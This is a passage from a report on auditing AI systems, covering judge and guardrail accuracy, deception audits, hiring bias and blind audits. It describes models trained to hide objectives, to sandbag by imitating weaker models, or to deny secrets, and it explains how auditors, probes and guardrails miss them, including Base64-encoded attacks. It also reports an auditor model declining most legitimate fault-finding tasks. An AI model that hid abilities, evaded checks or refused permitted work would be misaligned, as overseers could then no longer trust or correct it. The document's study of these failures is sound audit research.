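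Planting an error can also leave traces unrelated to the error. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in one part of Who&When Pro, the agent's written reasoning stops after the planted error, so picking the last step with any reasoning locates the error 99.7% of the time. A judge could therefore score almost perfectly on that part without understanding what went wrong.

Mohammadi's support desk allows a direct comparison between planted and natural faults. When Qwen2.5 14B played the agent in 60 episodes, automatic checks found 13 natural failures, all cases of the agent stopping too early. The step-checking judge flagged 6 of these, compared with 44 of the 50 early stops that Mohammadi had planted, so the planted faults made the judge look about twice as good as it was on natural ones. The planted version is clearly unfinished because it ends with a message that the agent is still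 looking into the request. In the seven natural failures that the judge missed, the agent looked up the order and then replied as though it had resolved the case. The sample is small, the same model acted as both agent and judge, and the automatic checks could not detect two of the six fault types.

The planted refunds had a similar flaw. In 75 runs, the agent paid the wrong amount but the reply stated the right one, and this mismatch gave a judge that read the steps an extra clue. When the model played the agent, all 20 of its refund replies stated the amount it had actually refunded.

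A poor result is more informative than a good one, because a checkpoint that misses an obvious planted fault will probably miss subtler natural ones too. An auditor can make the test more realistic by copying past failures. For example, the housing assistant's auditor could put back the outdated page that once produced a false deadline, and check that the resulting answer reads like one the assistant would normally write. Even then, the experimenter decides how many faults of each kind to include, so the overall detection rate applies only to that mix. An auditor needs records of real failures, such as a study of 150 production incidents, to learn which faults are common in practice.

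## How accurate the checkers are, and how test choices move the result

Another way to test a checker is to run it on outputs that people or other models have already labelled, then count its misses and false alarms. Its error rates can change sharply from one dataset to another.

### Guardrails on different data

*No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) compared 22 content filters, including small classifiers, commercial services and general-purpose LLMs with moderation instructions. The filters were tested on five sets of attacks and five sets of harmless prompts, some of which look dangerous. The table gives F1 scores, where 1 is perfect, for some of the filters on three of the ten sets.

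| Guardrail | Disguised attacks (WildJailbreak) | Attacks in long prompts | Harmless but suspicious (PHTest) | Seconds per attack prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | 0.16 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Llama Guard | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Enkrypt API | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, simple instructions | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, step-by-step reasoning | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 1.86 |

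Instructing Gemini to reason before deciding improved its scores on attacks, but Gemini also refused more harmless prompts and took over four times as long. This trade-off, which the paper's title refers to, applies when one guardrail becomes stricter, but it is much weaker across different guardrails. For example, Enkrypt's filter was faster than Llama Guard, better on all five attack sets and about as good on harmless prompts.

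The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, and company staff helped compile three of the five attack sets. Enkrypt's filter has the highest average score across all five sets, but it ranks 11th of 22 on the two sets from outside the company.

The paper doesn't report misses and false alarms separately, and F1 can hide how common each is. Amazon's Bedrock filter had an F1 score of 0.11 on a collection of everyday ChatGPT prompts. If all of those prompts count as harmless, that score means the filter passed only about 6% of them.

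Later studies that report the two error rates separately show how much they depend on the task. In *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 85% of one set of violations but only 54% of attacks on agents that use tools, with false-alarm rates of 9% and 10%. Its categories cover harmful content, which is only part of what can go wrong when an agent acts. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), a Llama Guard model rejected 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts, or 1.8%.

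A checker's accuracy also depends on where the checkpoint is placed. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested guardrails on agents that perceive and act in an environment, as robots do. Llama Guard wrongly flagged 2.7% of safe tasks at the perception stage and 18.4% at the planning stage, plausibly because a list of concrete actions looks riskier out of context. Another guardrail, EMBGuard, wrongly flagged 26.8% of safe tasks at the planning stage, and the agent completed only 45% of safe tasks, compared with 62% without a guardrail.

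Wu, Chen and colleagues tested 18 recent guardrails in August 2026 on a benchmark called *TRACE*, which is unrelated to the payment-system study of the same name described earlier. Each of its 5,000 entries contains a prompt, a model's written reasoning and its final response. The guardrails' average F1 was 0.76 on prompts, 0.71 on responses and 0.66 on reasoning. The best one for reasoning, YuFeng-XGuard-8B, missed 13.7% of unsafe examples and wrongly flagged 15.8% of safe ones. Its F1 on reasoning fell from 0.84 to 0.39 when attackers had encoded their requests, for example in Base64.

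Nearly half the reasoning in that benchmark is unsafe. In a service where only 1% of reasoning is unsafe, about 5% of YuFeng-XGuard's flags would be correct (see the section on mathematics). The benchmark's labels are also uncertain because they come mostly from a majority vote of three language models. A guardrail's correct answer could be scored as an error if those models were wrong.

Checkers can score much better in their developers' own tests. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reports that its guardrail missed 6 of 369 violations and wrongly flagged 1 of 238 harmless items. But the test items came from the domain the developers built it for. Llama Guard's drop from 85% to 54% is a reason to expect worse results outside that domain.

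### Checks at four stages of a research assistant

A deep research system plans an investigation, searches the web and writes a report. Huang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety*, added a checkpoint to each stage. Their system, DeepResearchGuard, stops the most serious cases, rewrites milder ones, and asks a person to decide when its confidence is low. They tested it with five models on 828 requests, some harmful and some harmless.

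| Stage | Unsafe items missed | Acceptable items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | 33–45% | 8–10% |
| Research plan | 10–15% | 16–58% |
| Web sources | 65–88% | Not reported |
| Final report | 41–61% | 0–6% |

The check on plans caught the most but raised the most false alarms. The check on final reports rarely raised a false alarm but missed about half of the unsafe reports. The source check did worst, even on the more favourable of the paper's two measures. This is a concern for the housing assistant, because an attacker might hide an instruction in a comment it retrieves.

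The researchers switched the checks on one by one to see what each contributed, using OpenAI's o4-mini throughout. Without any checks, the system defended against 32.4% of harmful cases. Adding the input check raised this to 45.1%, then the plan check to 48.4%, the source check to 50.1% and the output check to 53.7%. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 13.7% to 6.5%, almost entirely because of the input check.

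These contributions depend on the order of the checks. Each later check could add only what the earlier ones had missed, so the output check might have added far more than 3.6 points if it had come first. Even with all four checkpoints on, 46% of harmful cases got past the defences.

Replacing o4-mini with GPT-5 as the checker helped more than three of the four extra stages did. The defence rate rose from 53.7% to 62.5% and wrongful refusals fell slightly, from 6.5% to 5.9%, so a stronger model can reduce both kinds of error at once.

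### Detectors for unsupported statements

*HalluPeer* (September 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether detectors can find false statements in scientific peer reviews. Most of its data is for training and testing detectors, but one part is real reviews in which experts found 20 hallucinations. As an illustration, the last two columns of the table apply each detector's rates to 10,000 items, 100 of which contain a hallucination.

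| Detector | Found, out of 20 | False-alarm rate | Real flags | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, trained on the benchmark | 20 | 22.1% | 100 | 2,188 |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 19 | 29.5% | 95 | 2,921 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17 | 0.3% | 85 | 30 |

The trained detector found all 20 real errors, but a person would have to read about 23 flags to find one of them. With Claude, about three flags in four would be real, but it missed 15 of the errors. A journal editor who can check everything might prefer the trained detector, while an operator who wants to block bad answers automatically could use only Claude. The sensitivities are rough because the test had only 20 real errors, and finding all 20 is consistent with a true sensitivity as low as 86%.

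The same problem arises in systems that retrieve documents. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a pipeline that looks for unsupported claims and rewrites them. Measured against human labels, its checker found 86% of the unsupported claims, but only 40% of the claims it sent for repair were unsupported. The researchers had selected answers likely to contain errors. About 81% of their sample did, compared with 35% of the whole benchmark, so the 40% figure would probably be lower on ordinary answers. The selection step also missed 203 answers with errors, which the pipeline never repaired.

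*Hallucination detection in retrieval-augmented language models by Z-number evidence fusion* (2026) presents a detector meant to flag claims for human review, and warns against using it to certify an answer as true.

### When a document may be out of date

An answer can match its source perfectly and still be wrong if a newer document has replaced the source. An operator might therefore give an LLM judge a register of which documents have replaced which. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tests what happens when that register has gaps, as real ones usually do.

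Their November 2026 study used 48 technical standards from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) that newer standards had replaced. For each one, they wrote an incorrect answer, which cited the old document after its replacement, and three correct answers. One correct answer cited the new document, another cited the old document at a date before its replacement, and the third cited a different old document that a newer one had updated but not replaced. A judge that flagged every citation of an old document would therefore catch the errors but also flag correct answers.

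The judges could read the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents. When they also had a correct register, they caught 47 or 48 of the 48 errors, which a simple lookup would also have done. The researchers then deleted half the replacements from the register, so it listed 24 outdated documents as "in force".

| Judge | Caught of the 24, without the register | With the faulty register | With a warning that it is incomplete |
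|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

All four judges did worse with the register than without it, and most of the answers they missed passed without comment. Changing "in force" to the accurate "no replacement recorded" made little difference. When the researchers deleted a different random half of the replacements, every judge again caught fewer bad answers.

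The warning helped three of the judges, but their false alarms also returned. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 8 of the 48 documents that a newer one had only updated when it had no register, none when it had the faulty register without a warning, and 8 again with the warning. This suggests that, once warned, it largely ignored the register and went back to judging from the texts. The texts are an imperfect guide, since every updated document that the judges wrongly flagged had almost the same title as the newer one.

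An operator could run the lookup and the judge separately and flag an answer if either reports an error. On these figures, the lookup would catch 24 of the 48 errors, and Gemini, given only the texts, would catch 23 of the other 24. The combined total would be 47, compared with 25 when Gemini was also given the faulty register. Gemini would also raise false alarms on 6 of the 48 updated documents.

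The study also shows that the rule for counting a catch can change the result. Gemini judged 48 answers that cited the correct new document. It never claimed that the document was out of date, but it raised some other objection to 22 of the answers. Counting any objection as a flag would have given Gemini a false-alarm rate of 46%. Shah and colleagues counted an error as caught only if the judge gave the right reason.

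The experiment covers only one kind of document and four judges. The judges' losses also varied with which replacements were missing. For the housing assistant, the experiment is at least a reason to test a judge on superseded pages that the council's register omits.

### Judges that err on the same items

People often respond to an unreliable judge by adding more judges. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (September 2026, extended in October), Rao and Callison-Burch tested how much that helps. They compared three inexpensive LLM judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek with two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. The two decision models are Jev, which DeepEval also offers for checking faithfulness, and Perplexity's Decider.

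The judges graded 5,003 items from nine human-labeled datasets, including chemistry answers, medical chatbot replies, student essays and dialogues. Jev graded them all in 29 seconds for about 6 cents. The LLM judges cost 29 to 325 times as much and took at least 30 times as long, though they didn't all send the same number of requests at once. Jev was significantly less accurate than an LLM judge in only 4 of 27 comparisons, and significantly more accurate in another 4.

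None of the five checkers was reliable on every dataset. On the chemistry answers, each agreed with the human labels 76% to 81% of the time. On the student essays, Jev and the three LLM judges picked the exact level on the scale 13% to 30% of the time, compared with 51% for human raters. On a set of assistant replies, a rule that always gave the same grade was right 60% of the time, more often than any of those four. The Decider was right 63% of the time, but its training data included labels from the same source.

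Rao and Callison-Burch then checked how the three LLM judges had answered 84 items on which Jev was confident and wrong. Of the judges' 252 verdicts, 242 (96%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. If the errors had been independent, about 50% would have done so, based on how often each judge gave that wrong answer on similar items. For the Decider's confident errors, 87% of verdicts repeated the wrong answer, compared with an expected 48%. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated Jev's errors almost as often (95%).

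The median verdict of a panel of judges did not significantly beat the panel's most accurate member in any of the conditions tested, which weakens the case for using panels. On the seven sets that use graded scales, the judges also agreed with one another more than with the human labels. High agreement between judges in an audit therefore does not show that they are right.

Using a cheap judge first and sending only its doubtful cases to an expensive one had a similar result. On seven of the nine sets, such a combination matched the best LLM judge for less than half the cost. But it beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even when the researchers used the correct answers to choose the cut-off. The cheap judge decided only the cases where it was confident, and the other judges would have made the same mistakes on those.

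Some of these errors may be defensible. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on items labelled by several people, 62 were on items where those people disagreed. The human raters may also have followed conventions that weren't in the judges' written criteria, so better criteria could remove some of the shared errors, though the study didn't test that. For now, a rule or a person is probably a better second check than another LLM judge.

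### One system, many reported rates

When judges disagree, the published result also depends on which judge the auditor chose. Fogliato, Palia and colleagues measured this effect at Microsoft in *ASSERT* (August 2026), along with the effects of several other choices that audits often leave unstated.

ASSERT is a tool that runs an audit from a written specification. The auditor starts with a broad concern, such as deception, and a description of the system's use. An LLM drafts an exact definition and a list of behaviours that count for or against the system, which the auditor edits. The tool turns the list into scoring instructions and generates test scenarios. An LLM plays the user in conversations with the system, a judge scores the transcripts, and the tool calculates the share that comply. The specification records the choice made at each step, including the name of every model, so another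 auditor can repeat the audit or change one choice and see how that affects the result.

For the case study, the researchers defined deception by what a transcript shows, without trying to establish intent. A system fails if it misrepresents something that matters to the user, judged against the facts and documents supplied for the test. For example, a chatbot would fail if it claimed to have run some code but the transcript had no record of it. Six of the rubric's ten criteria describe bad behaviour, such as inventing evidence, and the other four describe good behaviour that the situation may call for, such as admitting uncertainty. A single violation fails the transcript.

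The researchers paired each of the six bad behaviours with each of four kinds of user pressure and wrote five scenarios for each pair, 120 in total. In the baseline audit, Grok 4.3 played the user for six turns, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was both the system under audit and the judge. The reported compliance rate was 82%. The researchers then changed one test choice at a time.

| What changed | Reported compliance rate |
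|---|---|
| Nothing, but the judge scored the same transcripts five more times | 81–83% |
| Nothing, but the conversations ran again three times | 82–87% |
| Results separated by kind of pressure | 77% (false premise) to 87% (request for an official account) |
| GPT-5.5 played the user instead of Grok 4.3 | Over 90% |
| Anthropic's Opus 4.7 judged the same transcripts | 80% |
| Grok 4.3 judged the same transcripts | 95% |
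| The judge flagged any plausible evidence of deception | About 80% |
| The judge flagged only clear, direct evidence | Over 90% |

The system under audit was GPT-5.5 throughout. Rerunning the same specification changed the rate by up to 5 points, while replacing the judge changed it by 15 points on identical transcripts. The rate was higher with GPT-5.5 as the user, which may mean that the system behaved better or that the new user gave it fewer opportunities to deceive.

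Two judges can also report similar totals while disagreeing on many transcripts. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 reported 82% and 80%, yet they disagreed on 26 of the 120 transcripts. At least one flagged 36 transcripts, but both flagged only 10. Opus more often objected when the system gave way slightly under pressure, while GPT-5.5 more often objected to literal mistakes. When each judge was asked for one overall verdict instead of ten separate ones, both reported 84% but still disagreed on 20 transcripts.

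The ranking of systems also changed. The researchers gave three systems the same scenarios and had the same three models judge all the transcripts.

| Judge | Compliance of GPT-5.5 | Compliance of Opus 4.7 | Compliance of Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 64% | 50% |
| Opus 4.7 | 80% | 97% | 67% |
| Grok 4.3 | 95% | 99% | 97% |

The GPT-5.5 and Opus judges each ranked their own model first, and each found that it complied far more often than the other judge's model. Of the 120 transcripts from Opus, the GPT-5.5 judge flagged 43 and the Opus judge flagged 4. These rankings fit earlier findings that judges favour their own outputs, but the Grok judge put Opus slightly ahead of Grok. The Grok judge's three scores are so close that they hardly distinguish the systems.

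All three systems were weakest on false statements according to the GPT-5.5 judge, but weakest at resisting pressure over several turns according to the Grok judge. A developer using these results to decide what to fix would therefore choose differently depending on the judge.

The number of criteria also matters, because one false alarm is enough to fail a transcript. If a judge wrongly flagged each criterion 1% of the time, and these errors were independent, a faultless system would pass all ten criteria in about 90% of transcripts. If the auditor merged the ten criteria into five with the same error rate, the system would pass in about 95%.

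Three smaller case studies gave mixed results. For conversations with people in crisis, the rate differed by more than 30 points between the harshest way of testing and a more natural mixture. For guesses about users' sensitive characteristics, no change the researchers tried moved the overall rate by more than about 6 points. An auditor can't tell whether a result is fragile or stable without trying alternatives.

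Without human labels, the study can't show which judge was right, only that at least two of them must often be wrong by any single standard. Rao and Callison-Burch found judges agreeing on wrong answers, whereas these judges disagreed about where deception begins. In both cases, only labels from outside the set of judges could show which answers were right. A written specification lets readers see the choices but doesn't guarantee that they are correct.

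### Realistic context in a hiring test

The instructions around a test case can affect the result as much as the judge does. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) used the perturbation method described earlier. They gave models real IT workers' CVs under names that suggested different races and genders, and asked the models to decide whom to interview. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate.

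With plain prompts, four open-source models treated the groups almost equally, with interview rates differing by about 2 percentage points or less. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, one model's gap between Black and White candidates grew from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no.

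Whenever such gaps appeared, they favoured Black over White candidates and women over men, though the gender gaps were generally smaller. Meta's description mentions people from all backgrounds, so Karvonen and Marks removed its language about diversity, but gaps of a similar size remained.

The effect of each detail was hard to predict. When the three commercial models had to explain their reasoning first, the racial gap disappeared. It returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. In that test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected nearly everyone. The largest gap averaged 12 points across four versions of the anti-discrimination instruction and was as high as 15 points with particular versions.

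Reading the explanations would not have revealed any of this. The researchers searched them for mentions of race or gender and had GPT-4o review them, but found none. They also examined 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the demographic signal changed, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender there either. An LLM judge at a checkpoint on the explanations would therefore have passed them, but counting the interview decisions exposed the gap.

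Removing names might not be enough either. When the researchers used anonymous CVs that listed membership of a university's alumni network, models favoured candidates from historically Black universities. A university can also suggest other things, such as prestige, but adjusting the models' internal representations of race reduced the gap, which supports the researchers' interpretation that the models were responding to race.

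The tests still left out much of real hiring, including detailed job descriptions, and covered only two racial groups and two genders. The models are from 2025, so the gaps in current models may be larger or smaller. Even so, an auditor needs to test a recruitment tool with the employer's actual instructions, because a model that passes with a plain prompt may fail with those.

### Before comparing two audits

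In the ASSERT study, rerunning one audit of one system gave results ranging from 82% to 87%. If one council reported that its housing assistant gave acceptable answers 82% of the time and another reported 87%, a resident or regulator would need to know how much each result varies when the same audit is rerun on the same system before drawing any conclusion from the difference.

The councils may also have measured different things. One might count an answer as acceptable if the retrieved documents don't contradict it, while the other requires the documents to support every claim. If one council used ordinary questions from residents and the other used hostile prompts, statistically correcting for the judge's errors won't make their rates comparable.

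The report should name the judge's model and version, give its instructions, and state how much evidence it needed before flagging an answer. It should also give the judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate on answers from the assistant being tested, since rates from another system may not carry over. If two councils used different judges, the simplest remedy is to exchange transcripts and have both judges score both sets. If the two judges rank the assistants differently, the scores can't show which assistant is better.

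Even if the gap doesn't reverse, it may be an artefact, because the two judges may share mistakes. The best protection is to have people label a random sample from each assistant. Fogliato and colleagues also sensibly suggest that the gap should probably not decide which system to release if it is smaller than the change caused by switching to another reasonable judge, simulated user or evidence bar.

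## Can an auditor who only sends queries find hidden flaws?

Even an accurate judge is useless if none of the auditor's queries triggers a failure. Researchers disagree about whether query-only access is enough for an adequate audit. Some have tested this by hiding flaws in models and asking auditors to find them.

### The argument over access

Casper and colleagues argue that query-only access, which they call black-box access, is not enough for a rigorous audit. They base this on earlier research rather than an experiment of their own.

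Nobody can try every sentence that a user might type, so the auditor has to guess which inputs matter. Earlier studies found that such guesses often miss backdoors and jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards). An auditor can prove that a failure exists by finding one query that triggers it, but can't rule out failures with any finite number of queries without making further assumptions.

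Test data can also mislead, because the result depends on which questions the auditor wrote. A developer who knows the questions can make this worse. If the council obtained an auditor's 300 questions, it could correct only those answers, and the assistant would pass with its search still faulty.

Even when queries expose a failure, they rarely reveal its cause. Asking the model to explain its answer helps little, because such explanations often differ from what produced the answer, as in the hiring test described earlier. The developer then has only a list of bad answers, and training the model on corrected versions may not remove the cause.

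Some of the strongest tests need the model's weights. With them, an auditor can calculate how a small change to an input would affect the output, and use that to find failures instead of trying changes blindly. Researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on closed models by first using this method on an open model. An auditor with the weights can also train the model on a few more examples, which may bring back harmful abilities that the developer had suppressed but not removed.

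Access to a model's internals can even provide evidence that a flaw is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might pander to users' political views. Queries can only show that it didn't do so in the conversations tested. It would be better evidence that it won't if nothing in its activations distinguished conservative users from liberal ones. They acknowledge that methods for reading activations are still imperfect. To limit the risk of leaks, they suggest that auditors run tests remotely on the developer's servers, or work on site as nuclear inspectors do.

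Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that every auditor should get at least query access, mainly because of the quality of the evidence it provides. If the housing assistant gives a resident the wrong savings limit, nobody can dispute that the system does this, whereas a flaw in its training data might or might not affect its answers. Queries also work on any model, so an auditor could ask the assistant the same questions after the council replaced its model. They reveal no trade secrets, cost less than other methods and can test situations that haven't arisen yet.

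Cen and Alur accept that queries are not always enough, because queries can't show what a developer intended or whether it followed good practice, and a person seeking legal redress may need more. To decide how much more access to grant, they treat an audit as a statistical test that begins with a presumption, as a trial does. If the law presumes that the housing assistant treats groups equally, the auditor must produce strong evidence that it doesn't. Under the opposite presumption, the burden of proof falls on the council. Once a regulator has set the presumption and the acceptable risk of error, statistics can determine what evidence the auditor needs, and therefore what access.

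The two sides mainly disagree about how much access auditors should have by default. Casper and colleagues want auditors to have weights and documentation for any audit that needs close scrutiny. Cen and Alur think full access is often unnecessary, because an audit procedure meant for many systems can't be tailored to the internals of each one.

Pipeline access answers some of the objections to queries.

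| Objection to queries | What pipeline access adds | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Rare failures are hard to find | Traces of real requests, if the operator shares them | Failures that no recorded request has triggered |
| Test data can mislead | A comparison between test questions and real ones | Fixes that cover only the test questions |
| Causes stay unknown | The stage where the error entered | Why the model misused a correct passage |
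| Stronger tests need weights | Very little | Attacks calculated from the weights, further training, evidence from activations |

It helps most with causes, as in the case of the invented deadlines.

### Blind audits of medical prediction models

In a blind test, experimenters hide flaws in some systems and ask an auditor who doesn't know where the flaws are to find them. Two studies from November 2026 used a language model as the auditor. The models it audited take a fixed list of facts about a patient and return a risk. They are not generative, so the results do not carry over directly to a system like the housing assistant.

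In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models on records from a large stroke trial to predict death or dependency from 25 facts such as age and blood pressure. They then made three flawed copies of each model and mixed these 24 copies with the eight sound originals. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times. It could run calculations and request predictions for invented patients but could not see the weights.

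| Planted flaw | Size | Runs that found it |
|---|---|---|
| The predicted risk is too low for one group of patients | A risk of 50% becomes 27% | 24 of 24 |
| A known danger sign lowers the risk instead of raising it | Depends on the sign | 21 of 24 |
| The risk jumps or drops at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay | A risk of 50% becomes 73% or 27% | 24 of 24 |

All three misses were on one model, in which the reversed danger sign had only a small effect. The three runs on each model always agreed, so there were effectively only 24 cases, and the true detection rate could be as low as 80%.

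The auditor also made many reports that were trivial or wrong. A program could check 1,089 of the reports, and 60% of those failed. Most of the failures described something the model did, but on a scale below the study's threshold. Another 164 reports, or 15% of those checked, described something the program could not find in the model.

In 21 of the 24 runs on sound models, the auditor listed at least one problem, so a reported problem was weak evidence that a model was faulty. The order of the list was more useful. In 68 of the 69 runs where the auditor found a planted flaw, it listed that flaw first. On the sound models, the first item passed the check in only 6 runs. Liu and Yang recommend having such an auditor propose problems and a program test each one with further queries before a person reads it.

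When the auditor also had the weights of two sound neural networks, its written summaries matched the networks' predictions about as well as they did without the weights, with an average R² of 0.951 instead of 0.947, where 1 is a perfect match. This comparison included no flawed models, so it does not show whether weights help an auditor find flaws.

Liu and Yang (2026) tested this in *Computation, not weight access*, using small networks trained on simulated patients with bleeding around the brain. They trained one network on records that undercounted deaths among women farmers over 65, who made up about 4% of patients. Such an undercount might happen if families took dying patients home. The auditor, again GPT-6 Astra, had to find the group whose risk the network underestimated. It also audited a network trained on accurate records.

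| What the auditor had | Found the group | False alarms on the accurate network |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, no calculator | 2 of 3 runs | 0 of 3 runs |
| Weights and a calculator | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Queries and a calculator | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

With a calculator, the auditor identified the group almost exactly, whether or not it could see the weights. On larger networks with other hidden relationships, all 12 query-only runs found the planted relationships, and six more runs on networks with nothing planted raised no false alarms. Liu and Yang conclude that the ability to compute mattered more than access to the weights. They cite a study by other researchers in which an auditor with few queries and no calculator did worse than one that read the weights, so a tight limit on queries could reverse the result.

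The auditor's instructions also mattered. In the runs in the table, a paragraph told it to make sensible assumptions and continue. When it was given only a one-line instruction to answer the request, it declined 17 of 21 tasks that involved finding or repairing faults, often on the grounds that the request left something undefined. Counting those refusals as clean results would have made an audit badly wrong.

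Conditions in both studies made flaws easier to find with queries. Each model had at most 25 inputs with known ranges and returned an exact number, so the auditor could change one input and measure the effect. In the stroke study, the prompt also named the three kinds of problem to look for, and Liu and Yang's script for those three kinds found all 24 flaws. The housing assistant, by contrast, accepts any sentence and may answer it differently each time, and nobody can list its possible faults in advance.

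### Language models trained to hide something

Tests on language models have been less encouraging. In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to exploit weaknesses in how its answers were scored and to hide that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams of human auditors discovered this hidden objective. This result alone doesn't show how much access mattered, and human teams can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer.

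Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor and varied its tools. They trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and not to disclose it. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, made ten guesses about the behaviour at the end of each investigation. The investigation counted as a success if any guess was right, which is a generous rule.

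| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus text completion with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus user sampling with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus prefilling with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus any one of these three methods without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat, plus changes to the activations meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |

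The successful methods avoid the normal chat format. In text completion, the model continues text that has no labels showing who is speaking. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message. In prefilling, the auditor writes the start of the model's answer. These methods did not help the agent until a helper model generated many varied prompts for it.

Sheshadri and colleagues call all three methods black-box because none of them requires access to the model's weights. But a member of the public using a chat service normally can't use any of these methods, so 35.5% is a better guide to what an auditor can find through queries alone.

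On the models that were easiest to audit, five tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40% to 47%, still well below the best black-box methods. On the hardest models, no tool of any kind added more than about 2 percentage points. When the agent received transcripts from another auditing tool, its overall success rate fell to 30.9%, partly because it followed up that tool's leads instead of exploring for itself.

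In one of the hidden behaviours, the model gave Anthropic's researchers nothing but positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. Ordinary chat rarely revealed this, and none of the activation-based tools helped. User sampling with a helper exposed it in 29 of 32 runs on two of the models, because those models began to write messages from people who said they worked at Anthropic. An auditor who varied only users' names and genders would not have found it.

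Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, also found prefilling more effective than reading activations. They trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One model, for example, adapted its advice to the user's gender but refused to say what that gender was. When the researchers began the model's reply with words such as "My secret is:", a second model acting as auditor identified the secret more than 90% of the time in two of three settings. In the third, where the secret was a single word, every method did poorly against direct questions.

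In an earlier draft of the paper, methods that read activations looked unrealistically good on that third setting because the training was so narrow that it left clear signs of the secret in the activations. The researchers corrected this by mixing unrelated conversations into the training. Tests with planted secrets can therefore exaggerate how much access to internals helps.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test, led by the UK's AI Security Institute. Sandbagging means hiding an ability by doing badly on tests of it. One team prepared five models, and another tried to work out which were sandbagging. In the first round, the auditors had 160 hours of staff time to read transcripts and try different prompts. They could also use probes, which look for signs of deception in a model's activations, but didn't trust the probes enough to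 rely on them. In the second round, they had another 80 hours and could train the models. The percentages are the auditors' own estimates of the chance that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it really did | First round | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Hid its ability on many tasks | 25% (wrong) | 96% (right) |
| Oak | Hid its ability on hacking exercises | 93% (right) | 49% (wrong) |
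| Baobab | Nothing wrong, but used odd double negatives | 92% (wrong) | 92% (wrong) |
| Maple | Nothing wrong, but switched languages | 91% (wrong) | 49% (right) |
| Yew | Nothing wrong, but a small model made to look large | 95% (wrong) | 95% (wrong) |

The auditors were right about one model in the first round and two in the second, while coin tosses would have been right about 2.5 on average. After the first round, they named Cedar as the only model fit to deploy. Even their correct verdict on Oak rested partly on a reasoning test on which Oak was not sandbagging.

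Cedar was convincing because its makers had trained it to imitate a real but weaker model, including its mistakes. Oak did badly when the list of available tools was indented by the usual four spaces and performed at full strength when it was indented by two. An auditor with pipeline access could read the whole list and still have no reason to suspect the spacing.

Further training was the most useful form of access. Training on a single correct worked example from the relevant test restored the full ability of both sandbagging models, although the auditors ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking exercises. Some of the sound models also improved, so improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

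This supports Casper and colleagues' claim that further training can reveal hidden abilities. These experiments give weaker support to their case for reading activations. But the game involved only one team of auditors, and its makers trained the models to underperform. Models that learn to sandbag in some other way could be easier or harder to catch.

### What a small number of queries can measure

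Measuring something specific takes far fewer queries than searching for an unknown flaw. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) presents BAFA, a method for estimating how much better a system works for one group than for another. It suits systems that score each item, such as by how likely a comment is to be toxic.

For each group, the auditor calculates the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. If the AUC is 0.90 for comments about men and 0.80 for comments about women, the gap is 0.10. To estimate the gap, BAFA trains two small models to reproduce the scores collected so far, one with the largest gap consistent with those scores and the other with the smallest. It then queries the comments on which the two models disagree most, because the answers should narrow the range between the two gaps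 fastest. When the range is narrow enough, BAFA reports its midpoint.

The table shows how many queries it took to bring the average error below 0.02. The comparison method, stratified sampling, draws items at random but keeps the groups in proportion.

| System | True gap | BAFA | Stratified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate-speech classifier with a planted bias | About 0.14 | 144 | 5,956 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, inferring people's occupations from biographies | 0.02 to 0.045 | 340 | 1,748 |

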